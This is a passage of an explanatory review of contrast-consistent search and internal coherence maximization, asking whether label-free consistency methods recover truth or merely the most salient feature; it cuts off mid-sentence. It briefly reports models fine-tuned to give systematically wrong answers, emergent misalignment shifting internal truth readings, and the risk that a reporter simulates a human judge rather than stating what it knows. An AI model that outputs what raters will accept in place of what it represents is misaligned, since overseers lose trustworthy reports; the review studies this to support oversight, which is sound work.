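# Does consistency find truth, or the most salient feature? The assumption behind contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization

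## Why look for truth without human labels, and what does "salient" mean?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment, which produces a base model. They then train it further on human judgements, called labels, until it behaves as an assistant. These labels can be example answers that people wrote or ratings of which of two replies is better. Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get a model to apply what it has learned to a task without any correct labels for that task.

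Most of the argument about whether consistency finds truth concerns two methods. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). Both methods search for answers that are consistent with one another, on the assumption that those answers are likely to be the true ones.

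People can label answers that they can check. For tasks that people cannot check, Burns and colleagues describe two ways that training can go wrong. A model trained to imitate human writing picks up human misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that raters like may output errors that the raters cannot detect. In both cases the model does well on its training objective, so they do not expect size alone to fix the problem. A more capable model might just be better at predicting what a rater will accept.

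Wen and colleagues showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post a man was more likely to have written. The annotators were right 60% of the time on the test set and 53.8% of the time on the examples meant for training, where guessing gives 50%. A model given correct labels reached about 80%, but the human labels did not bring out that ability in full. These accuracies could be measured because the bloggers had reported their own gender. For a task that is truly beyond people, there would be no such record of the right answers.

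The rest of this report uses four yes/no questions as an example. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" come from Burns and colleagues. The other two are "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?" and "Is this long program free of security flaws?", asked about a program that no reviewer has the time or skill to check properly. Human labels work well enough for the first three. For the program, the label records whether the code looked safe to the reviewer, so the model that best fits such labels is one that predicts the reviewer's impression.

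### Three things a method might recover

Suppose a method answers every question on the list. Its answers might match the truth, such as whether the program actually has a flaw. They might instead match what the model's internal information implies, which can be wrong or incomplete. Or they might match an opinion, either that of people in general or that of a character in the prompt.

"Knowledge" is an imprecise word for a model's internal information. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use it as shorthand for real-world information encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They point out that researchers have no answer key for "what the model knows, as opposed to what we think we know". A benchmark can't serve as one because it records the true answer, or somebody's best attempt at it, rather than what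 the model knows.

The problem of getting at this information is called eliciting latent knowledge, a name from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the usual approach is some version of asking the model, but people cannot be sure this will recover information that the model has and they lack. The 2021 report, as summarised in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), contrasts two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the judge's limited evidence. If asked about the program, the translator would mention a flaw that the model has registered, while the simulator would mention it only if the judge would have noticed it.

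There is decent evidence that a model's outputs can conflict with its internal information. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and could still read the correct answer from the models' internal states even then. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to play historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false. They scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character exchanges per figure, their larger model took on the identity 98.4% of the time, but the scores of falsehoods the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05.

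The character's opinions still affected the internal reading, though. In the same experiments, falsehoods that the figure would have accepted scored higher than equally false statements that the figure would have rejected. This held for all 15 personas under both prompting and fine-tuning. A different kind of fine-tuning, emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general), moved the scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. So training can shift the internal reading along with the outputs.

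On questions about cats and sums, the truth, the model's information and public opinion all agree, so a method that scores well on them could be recovering any of the three. The three differ on the program and on questions where most people are mistaken, and such questions motivated the search for label-free methods.

### Activations, probes and golden labels

As a model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Researchers usually take the list at the final position because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, the model is designed so that information from all the earlier text can reach that position. This turns "Are cats mammals? Yes" into a single list of numbers, written φ(x), which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

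A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off that point. The usual form is

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a direction in the space, θ·φ(x) measures how far the point lies along it, and b shifts the result. The function σ then converts that result to a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the text is true. Finding θ and b is routine with labels, and Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. CCS searches for θ and b without labels, using a rule described in the next section.

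Golden labels are a benchmark's own correct answers. Researchers use them to score a method, and also to train a comparison model or probe whose accuracy serves as a ceiling. Across five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 67.2% from the models' own outputs, after adjusting them to balance the two answers, and 83.7% from a probe trained on golden labels. Some of this gap comes from information that the activations carry but the outputs don't express. Some of it may arise only because labels teach the probe what the task is, and the two accuracies alone aren't enough to work out how much each explanation contributes.

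Golden labels are also a little less reliable than the name suggests. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the golden label for which of two replies is more helpful and harmless is the majority vote of four people. For school mathematics problems, they had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the intermediate steps against reference solutions. The accuracy these papers report is agreement with such labels, which is a good proxy for truth in arithmetic but a weaker one for helpfulness.

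Even a highly accurate probe may detect something other than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges a similar limitation of truth probes and gives preliminary evidence that consistent "truth directions" appear only in more capable models. Burns and colleagues add that the model must be able to evaluate the statement and must actually do so while processing it. A model might have all the information needed to detect the flaw in the program, yet compute nothing about that flaw when it processes the sentence "This program is free of security flaws".

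### Agreement in place of labels

The proposal is to use logical consistency in place of human labels. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to "Are cats mammals?", so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to one. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies constraints of this kind and that few other features inside a model are likely to. If they are right, searching for a feature that satisfies the constraints should find truth. ICM applies a related idea to the labels themselves and looks for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

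Looking for truth without human labels is attractive partly because the method isn't trained to match raters' opinions. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a largely cautionary review of CCS, Fabien Roger grants that unsupervised methods scale better and might be less prone to recover merely "what a human would say". But people still choose the questions, write the prompts and decide which logical rules to impose, and the model itself learned from human text.

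Answers can be consistent and still wrong. The five annotators of the blog posts never ranked post A over post B and also B over A, yet their labels were poor. Someone who answered every astronomy question as Aristotle would is also consistent. Logical rules rule out contradictory sets of answers but leave many others, so something else must determine which set a method finds. Researchers most often call this salience.

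### Two senses of salience

Salience means how prominent a feature is to a model. The literature uses the term in two main ways that are easy to confuse.

One sense of "salient" is geometric. For each question on the list, we take the activations for the version ending in "Yes" and the version ending in "No" and subtract one from the other, which gives one arrow per question. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these arrows differ most, called the top principal component. A feature is salient in this sense if it accounts for a lot of the spread among the arrows. If truth is the most salient feature, the questions whose answer is "Yes" will fall towards one end of the top principal component and those whose answer is "No" towards the other.

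Burns and colleagues use "salient" in this sense in a passage headed "Truth is a salient feature". Sorting the questions by the top principal component alone gave 70.1% accuracy, slightly above the 67.2% from the models' outputs. They also found that CCS often did well with very few examples, and sometimes with a single pair. They took this as a sign that the direction is easy to find.

Geometric salience depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model. Burns and colleagues describe "two salient differences" between the halves of a pair: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The final word would otherwise dominate, so they subtract each group's average activation to remove it. After that step, truth is the most salient difference on those datasets and with those prompts. A different layer or wording could change which feature is most salient.

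The other sense of "salient" concerns labelling and doesn't require looking inside the model. Suppose a model is shown two labelled examples, "Are cats mammals?" with "Yes" and "Is 22+59=237?" with "No". The labels fit the rule "answer correctly" and the rule "say Yes to questions about animals" equally well, but the two rules give different answers to the next question, "Are cats reptiles?". The salient concept is the one the model most readily infers from the prompt and the examples, and here most people would expect it to be correctness. Wen and colleagues rely on this sense when they write that their score favours labels reflecting "a single concept according to the model".

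The ICM paper also includes a task designed to show the method's limits. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun was labeled "better", but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. The paper's explanation is that the preference is not salient, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The activations may well still differ sharply within each pair, since exactly one poem contains the word. A feature can be prominent in the activations even if the model would never infer it from the prompt, so evidence about one sense of salience does not automatically apply to the other.

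Both senses have the same problem when used to explain a result, because researchers often infer salience from the result itself. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) added various distracting features to mathematics problems and found that some reduced accuracy far more than others. It hypothesised, reasonably, that the more damaging features are the more salient ones. But if the only evidence that a feature is salient is that methods find it, then the claim that methods find the most salient feature cannot turn out false. Farquhar and colleagues come close to this when they explain "most prominent" as "favoured by inductive biases", because inductive biases are a training procedure's leanings towards some solutions over others that fit equally well, so the most prominent feature is by definition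 the one the procedure favours.

To avoid circularity, we can measure salience separately, before testing which feature a method finds. A partial way to do this is to look at the geometry of the activations. Farquhar and colleagues plotted activations along their top three principal components, which shows which grouping stands out without using the probe they trained. This is informative for CCS, whose rule doesn't refer to spread. It is uninformative for a method that sorts by the top principal component, because that method finds the most salient direction by definition. The poem task also avoids the circularity, because its designers predicted the failure from what they took to be the model's concept of a good poem. But it is an extreme case and gives no way to rank two plausible concepts.

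*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studies a different problem but offers a cleaner way to measure salience. It uses "factual salience" to mean how strongly a model's parameters represent a fact. A model was asked for the identifier of a biomedical term 50 times, with randomness in its answers, and the term counted as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. Terms were also divided into those above and below a 10% success rate. These measurements were made before fine-tuning, so they can be used to test whether salience predicts what the model later learns. The study is about single facts, and its measure would not transfer directly to comparing the salience of truth with that of a character's opinion. A measure for that comparison would have to rank the two before anyone runs CCS or ICM.

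The salience prior is the assumption, usually unstated, that truth is the most salient feature that satisfies the method's objective. For CCS, the natural reading of "salient" is geometric, while for ICM the most salient feature is the concept that the model most readily infers. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues are unusually open about this assumption. They list among the idealised conditions of their tests that no prevalent feature was more salient than the correct answers, and they warn that such techniques may fail where some "consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". Golden labels would expose that failure on a benchmark, but Canavan and colleagues point out that in real use, where the correct labels are missing by design, it could go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Anyone who uses the program's verdict without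 those labels is relying on the salience prior.

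## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth without labels?

CCS takes a list of yes/no questions and a language model with fixed weights, and trains a probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), that can then answer new questions. Burns and colleagues write each question as a pair of opposite texts. Training looks for the θ and b that minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe's answers break two simple rules. It uses neither the correct answers nor the model's own outputs.

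### From questions to normalised activations

The first step is to write each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x+ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x− = "Are cats mammals? No". One of these is true and the other is false, and nobody needs to know which. The answers can be any two opposite labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. News articles can have many topics, so Burns and colleagues took the right topic and one wrong topic, put them in random order and used "choice 1" and "choice 2" as the answers. They needed the correct label to build each pair, because otherwise both choices might have been wrong, but they did not give it to the probe.

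The researchers then run the model on each text and record its activations at the final position, φ(x+) and φ(x−). A probe that detected only the final word could give 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would answer "Yes" to every question.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise each half separately. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, and then do the same for the "No" texts:

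φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+ and φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−

They also rescale the activations, though they find this less important. To see what the subtraction does, suppose the activations were just two numbers. The first is 5 for a text ending in "Yes" and −5 for a text ending in "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
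| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts average (−5, 0), so subtracting each group's own average removes the difference between the endings and leaves only the difference in truth. The average of all four texts is (0, 0), so subtracting that instead would change nothing.

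Normalisation preserves truth only if the questions have a mixture of right answers. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and normalisation would remove truth along with the ending. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, but someone with unlabelled questions cannot do this. A moderate imbalance is less serious, since in the toy example every text would still be on the correct side of zero.

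Real activations may contain many other differences between the two halves. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that CCS removes the most salient difference and then implicitly relies on knowledge being the next most salient one. So a version of the salience prior is present before training starts.

### The loss

For each question, the loss adds two terms:

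L_consistency = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The probe's total loss is the average of this sum over all the questions. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The 0.2 implies a probability of 0.8 that the answer is "Yes", which is 0.1 away from the 0.9, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the two outputs is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total is 0.05. Here are some other cases:

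| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The consistency term penalises a probe for labelling both answers true or both false. A probe could still reduce this term to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence term rules this out because it is small only when at least one of the outputs is close to 0. Used alone, it would allow a probe to label every text false. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false.

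The table also shows that calling both answers true has twice the loss of calling both false. Farquhar and colleagues trace this to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They see no reason to want this downward bias, so they replace the term with the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). Several later experiments use this corrected version.

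Training starts from a random θ and adjusts it in small steps that reduce the loss. Burns and colleagues repeated this ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that again needs no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as one answer and anything below it as the other.

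### Why the confidence term favours salient directions

The confidence term favours directions along which the activations spread widely, even though the loss has no explicit term for spread. The function σ gives a value near 0 or 1 only when its input is far from zero. The input can be moved away from zero by making θ longer, which magnifies every difference, or by pointing θ along a geometrically salient direction, where the activations already lie far from zero.

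Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested how much this matters by removing each term in turn. They used activations from Llama-2-7b on five datasets where CCS does well, and trained 30 probes from different random starts. Average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both terms, 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone, and only 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone.

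The confidence term must do more than stop probes from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem trained probes without the term and blocked the two routes to that solution by fixing the length of θ and removing the directions in which the data doesn't vary at all. Even so, accuracy stayed between 58% and 74%.

They then compared the probes' directions with the principal components of the activations. On film reviews, the probes trained for consistency alone had almost no overlap with the first few components. The probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Full CCS fell in between. They explain that this overlap helps accuracy partly because the pairs are built to differ in one respect, so that difference is often among the most prominent features of the data.

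The confidence term worked alone in the 2025 experiments because the probes had no bias term b and normalised activations average to zero. Such a probe cannot push every text to the same side, so it avoids the failure Burns and colleagues warn about, where the confidence term allows a probe to call everything false.

Laurito and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with algebra. Let X and Y be the positions of the normalised "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average to zero, so the variance of their difference is

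Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all questions. E(X²) and E(Y²) are large when the texts lie far from zero, which makes for confident answers. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes for consistent ones. A direction along which the pairs differ a lot therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

Among the features that pass the consistency test, the CCS loss tends to be lower for the more salient ones. This isn't guaranteed, because a long enough θ can turn even a small difference into confident answers.

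### Which side is "true"?

A trained probe sorts the texts into two groups, but the loss doesn't identify which group is true. In the table above, outputs of 1 and 0 have the same loss as outputs of 0 and 1. Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every probability p to 1 − p and flips every answer. With the corrected confidence term, the loss stays the same, so a probe that gets 90% of its questions right has the same loss as its flipped version, which gets 90% wrong. With the original term, the loss can shift slightly, but only because that term favours low outputs, whether or not they are correct.

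Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring both versions against the correct test labels and reporting the higher accuracy. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes this as extracting one bit of information from the labels. For a probe that guesses at random, the effect is small. On 400 test questions, choosing the better of the two versions would raise its expected score from 50% to about 52%.

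But in the same review, Fabien Roger tested untrained probes with random parameters, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Many directions in the activations evidently line up with the right answers to some extent, and a direction that lines up backwards also scores well once its answers are flipped. So 50% is a misleading baseline for CCS, and Roger recommends comparing it with random probes instead. One of the CCS authors replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, which is a reasonable point about those datasets.

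Burns and colleagues also describe how one could, in principle, identify the true group without labels, though they did not use this method in their main evaluations. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different groups. If the groups separate true from false, exactly one of the two statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. The method assumes that the model can evaluate such combinations and that the groups reflect truth. If the probe had found some character's opinions instead, the test would at best reveal which statements the character rejects.

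Researchers still tend to use labels here. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported model output, trains its CCS probe without labels, then uses the training labels to decide whether to flip the score. This is cleaner than using the test labels, but it is still a small amount of supervision. For the program that nobody can check, a practical approach would be to set the direction with easy questions, such as the one about cats. That would work if the probe detects the same feature in easy and hard questions, but nobody can check this on the hard ones.

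### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models released between 2019 and 2021 on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying topics, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, completing stories and answering questions that need common sense. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, with 60% used for training and 40% for testing. Each dataset had 8 to 13 different prompts.

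The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes the model's own answer to a question posed without worked examples. Calibrating it so that its predictions were split evenly between the two answers raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over all datasets and prompts.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
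| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point margin depends a lot on T5, and across the other four models it is just under two points. A little of the margin may also come from using golden labels to choose the better side, which zero-shot prompting doesn't do. But CCS was less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

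I wouldn't read much into a margin of this size either way. The 2022 result was new because a probe performed this well without labels or model outputs.

Two further experiments support that more convincingly than the average does. In the first, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each one separately. So the probe was not relying on a quirk of one dataset, though many tasks could share a feature other than truth. In the second, they used a version of DeBERTa, placed the label in the middle of the text and read the model at the end, which should have made its outputs of little use. CCS still got 93.7% on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% from the outputs.

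The test with misleading prompts came closest to the original purpose of recovering what a model represents internally even when its output is false. The researchers put several absurd answers before each question, such as that human life expectancy is 10 years and that telescopes work by beams from the eye. For UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

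This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The prefix substantially damaged the outputs of only one model, UnifiedQA, and DeBERTa's CCS accuracy fell by more than its zero-shot accuracy (3.1 points against 0.8). Even in UnifiedQA, CCS held up only on activations from the encoder, which reads the input. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did. They did not test a model that was actively lying.

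Later work by Roger also found that probes can be accurate on new questions without being consistent. Their loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. The probes often called both answers true or both false, but they were still accurate because they usually gave the right one a higher probability. For example, if a probe gives "Yes" 0.99 and "No" 0.8, its loss is about 1.26, but the average of 0.99 and 1 − 0.8 is just under 0.6, which counts as "Yes". The CCS author who replied to the review considered the gap between training and test questions less important for an unsupervised method, since one can always train on the questions of interest. That is a fair point about using the method, but it doesn't explain why the answers remain accurate when the consistency rule fails.

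Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem got 99% on statements about cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, but only 59% on a test of cause and effect and 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On some other datasets, the result depended heavily on the random start. They attribute the unreliable cases to pairs that don't isolate a single difference.

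### Two claims about why it works

Burns and colleagues expect CCS to find truth because truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy" and because "representations of truth tend to be salient".

Either claim could hold without the other. If very few features satisfied the loss, CCS could find truth even where truth was not prominent, given thorough enough training. If many features satisfied the loss, CCS could still score well, but only where truth was more prominent than the others. High accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fits both explanations, because those datasets contain no feature deliberately added to compete with truth. The claim about consistency is easier to examine on its own, because it concerns the loss and can be checked with algebra. Farquhar and colleagues have proved that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the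 loss just as well.

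## Does consistency single out truth?

Burns and colleagues justified CCS partly by claiming that few features other than truth would satisfy its rules. Farquhar and colleagues answered with two proofs that any way of sorting the questions can satisfy them.

### Every set of answers can reach zero loss

Let h be any yes/no property of a question. It could be "the right answer is Yes", or something irrelevant such as "the question begins with the word 'Is'". We write h(q) = 1 if question q has the property and h(q) = 0 if it doesn't. The first theorem is about a probe that simply reports this property:

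p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

Whatever h is, this probe has the lowest possible loss. To prove it, we put these values into the two terms of the loss:

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The probe's final answer, ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))], also equals h.

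Here are two such probes on the four example questions. Suppose the program has a flaw that nobody has noticed, so the right answer to the last question is "No". Each cell gives p(x+), then p(x−).

| Question | Sorted by truth | Sorted by "begins with 'Is'" | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22+59=237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Does the Sun orbit the Earth? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
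| Is this long program free of security flaws? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The second probe gets three of the four questions wrong and has the same loss as the first. A third probe could predict what a human reviewer would answer. A reviewer who missed the flaw would be right about the cats, the sum and the Sun, but wrong about the program. Those answers also have zero loss, so the loss alone cannot distinguish truth from the human judgement that CCS was meant to avoid.

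Four yes/no questions give eight texts, which can be labelled true or false in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Requiring exactly one true text in each pair leaves 2⁴ = 16 labellings, one for each possible set of answers to the four questions. The rules therefore remove every labelling that contradicts itself, but they don't rule out any set of answers. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change this.

### The same is true of imperfect probes

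A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. The second theorem covers ordinary probes, including low-confidence ones. For any probe p and any set of target answers g, there is a new probe that gives the answers g and has the same loss as p. The new probe matches p wherever p already gives the target answer, and everywhere else it replaces both of p's probabilities with one minus their value.

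In symbols, if f(q) is the answer that p gives to question q, the new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The bracket is 0 where the two answers match and 1 where they differ. Combining p with 0 leaves p unchanged, and combining it with 1 gives 1 − p.

This theorem needs the corrected confidence term, which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". Flipping the probe's answers changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 both times. The original confidence term uses only the smaller output, so it falls from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01, and the flipped probe, which gives "No" the higher output, has the lower loss. The corrected term squares the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, which are the same four numbers before and after the flip, so the total loss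 is 0.02 for both probes. The original term favored low outputs for reasons unrelated to truth, so correcting it doesn't weaken the argument.

A low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. Burns and colleagues kept the probe with the lowest loss out of ten, which favours confident and consistent probes, but a probe for the wrong feature can be just as confident and consistent.

### Existing is different from being found

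Farquhar and colleagues are careful to claim only that these probes exist as mathematical functions. They have not proved that a linear probe can express them, or that training would find one.

A linear probe classifies every question using one direction in the activations. Reversing the signs of θ and b flips all its answers. Flipping only some of them requires a direction that distinguishes those questions from the rest. The activations may well contain such a direction for questions that begin with "Is", since a model has to process the words of the question. There is much less reason to expect one for a randomly chosen set of questions.

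A linear probe can, however, memorise arbitrary answers to its training questions. GPT-J's activations contain 4,096 numbers for each text, and the probe has a weight for each number. Training on 600 questions with one prompt gives only 1,200 texts. Unless the activations line up in some special way, then for any set of answers that includes both a "Yes" and a "No", there is a θ that produces those answers as confidently as we like. Such a probe would be useless on new questions. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine prompts per dataset together, which makes such memorisation harder.

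Training doesn't explore all these possibilities evenly. In the 2022 experiments, θ started with length 1 and changed over 1,000 small steps. A direction along which the activations spread widely produces confident answers early on, while memorising an arbitrary list would probably take a long, precisely tuned θ. Such tendencies, called inductive biases, determine which of the probes with equal loss training finds. Farquhar and colleagues write that the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model may influence these biases, but they know of no robust argument that any of the three favours knowledge.

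Inductive bias matters in ordinary supervised learning too, but there the labels fix the right answers to the training questions, and the bias only has to determine the answers to new ones. CCS has no labels, so the bias has to determine the answers to the training questions as well.

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to work by Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) on disentangled representations, in which each number stands for one separate factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. Different descriptions can fit the same data equally well. For example, if two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve, we can rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that each number mixes both factors, and the data will look exactly as before. Researchers can't identify the original axes from unlabelled data alone, so they need either some supervision or assumptions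 about the model and the data.

I think CCS can be defended as a tool despite these existence proofs, because such proofs are easy to construct and many methods work well without a proof that they must. But this defence doesn't support the original argument for CCS, which was that the loss itself would pick out truth.

### Would more logical rules help?

CCS uses only the relation between a statement and its negation. A stricter method could also use conjunctions, so that "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be true exactly when both halves are. The feature "begins with 'Is'" would probably fail this test. But logical rules only connect statements to one another, so they can't establish that cats are mammals. Given ten unrelated statements, we can choose any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false and then work out the truth value of every compound statement without contradiction.

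The features most likely to satisfy stricter consistency rules are somebody's beliefs. A person who thinks that the Sun orbits the Earth can still reason correctly with "and" and "not". Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such viewpoints, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict text. They speculate that future methods with extra consistency rules will avoid the silliest errors but still confuse a simulated character's beliefs with the model's own knowledge.

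Collin Burns had suggested a way around this. If only a few truth-like features survive, researchers could list them and use a little extra information to pick the right one. With eight candidates, three questions with known answers could be enough, if each question ruled out half of those remaining. The disagreement is therefore about how many candidates there are. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, because such features would be useful to a model. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many there are. In a talk, Farquhar's colleague Vikrant Varma mentioned another possibility, which is to study a model's internal workings and look for structural differences between how it represents truth and how it represents other features.

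A similar limit applies to methods that use only a model's written answers. Song (2026), in *Relational Response Fields*, considers asking a model related versions of a question when we know how the answers should relate. For example, two paraphrases should get the same answer, and a distance in metres should be 1,000 times the distance in kilometres. If the true distance is 3 kilometres and the model answers "5 kilometres" and "5,000 metres", both answers are wrong but the relation holds. Song proves that no method that uses only violations of the relations can detect an error that satisfies all of them.

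In simulations, Song added errors of this kind and measured a violation of zero to within rounding, although the answers were far from the truth. Repeating each relation up to sixteen times made the truth no easier to recover. Adding an "anchor", a piece of independently trusted evidence such as the result of running some code, did help. Song acknowledges that the mathematics is mostly standard. It also doesn't apply directly to CCS, which uses the activations as well as the rules, so anything CCS learns about which consistent answers are true has to come from the activations.

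### How much does the consistency loss add?

If the special structure of truth explained the success of CCS, methods without the CCS loss should do clearly worse. Burns and colleagues also tested two such methods. Both take the difference between the activations of the two halves of each pair and look for a direction that sorts these differences into two groups.

The first uses the top principal component of the differences. The second looks for a direction along which they form two tight and well-separated clumps, by minimising

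L = (variance among the negative values + variance among the positive values) / total variance

This resembles a standard technique called linear discriminant analysis (LDA), except that it uses no labels. Burns and colleagues included it because variance is a flawed measure of importance. Stretching a direction in the activations changes the variance along it, even if the later layers are adjusted so that the network behaves exactly as before. Geometric salience in general has the same problem, since it depends partly on a scale that makes no difference to the model's behaviour. Stretching does not affect the ratio above.

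CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, the top principal component 70.1% and the LDA-like method 70.2%, so the simpler methods reached more than 98% of CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the 2022 results in which the figure was roughly 97–98%. These ratios slightly overstate how close the simpler methods came, because guessing already gives 50%. Counting only the accuracy above 50%, they got about 95% of what CCS got. The averages exclude T0, where CCS beat the top principal component by 12 points.

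The results are close partly because the three methods are more alike than they look. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that CCS answers "Yes" when p(x+) is greater than p(x−). Since σ always increases with its input, this happens exactly when

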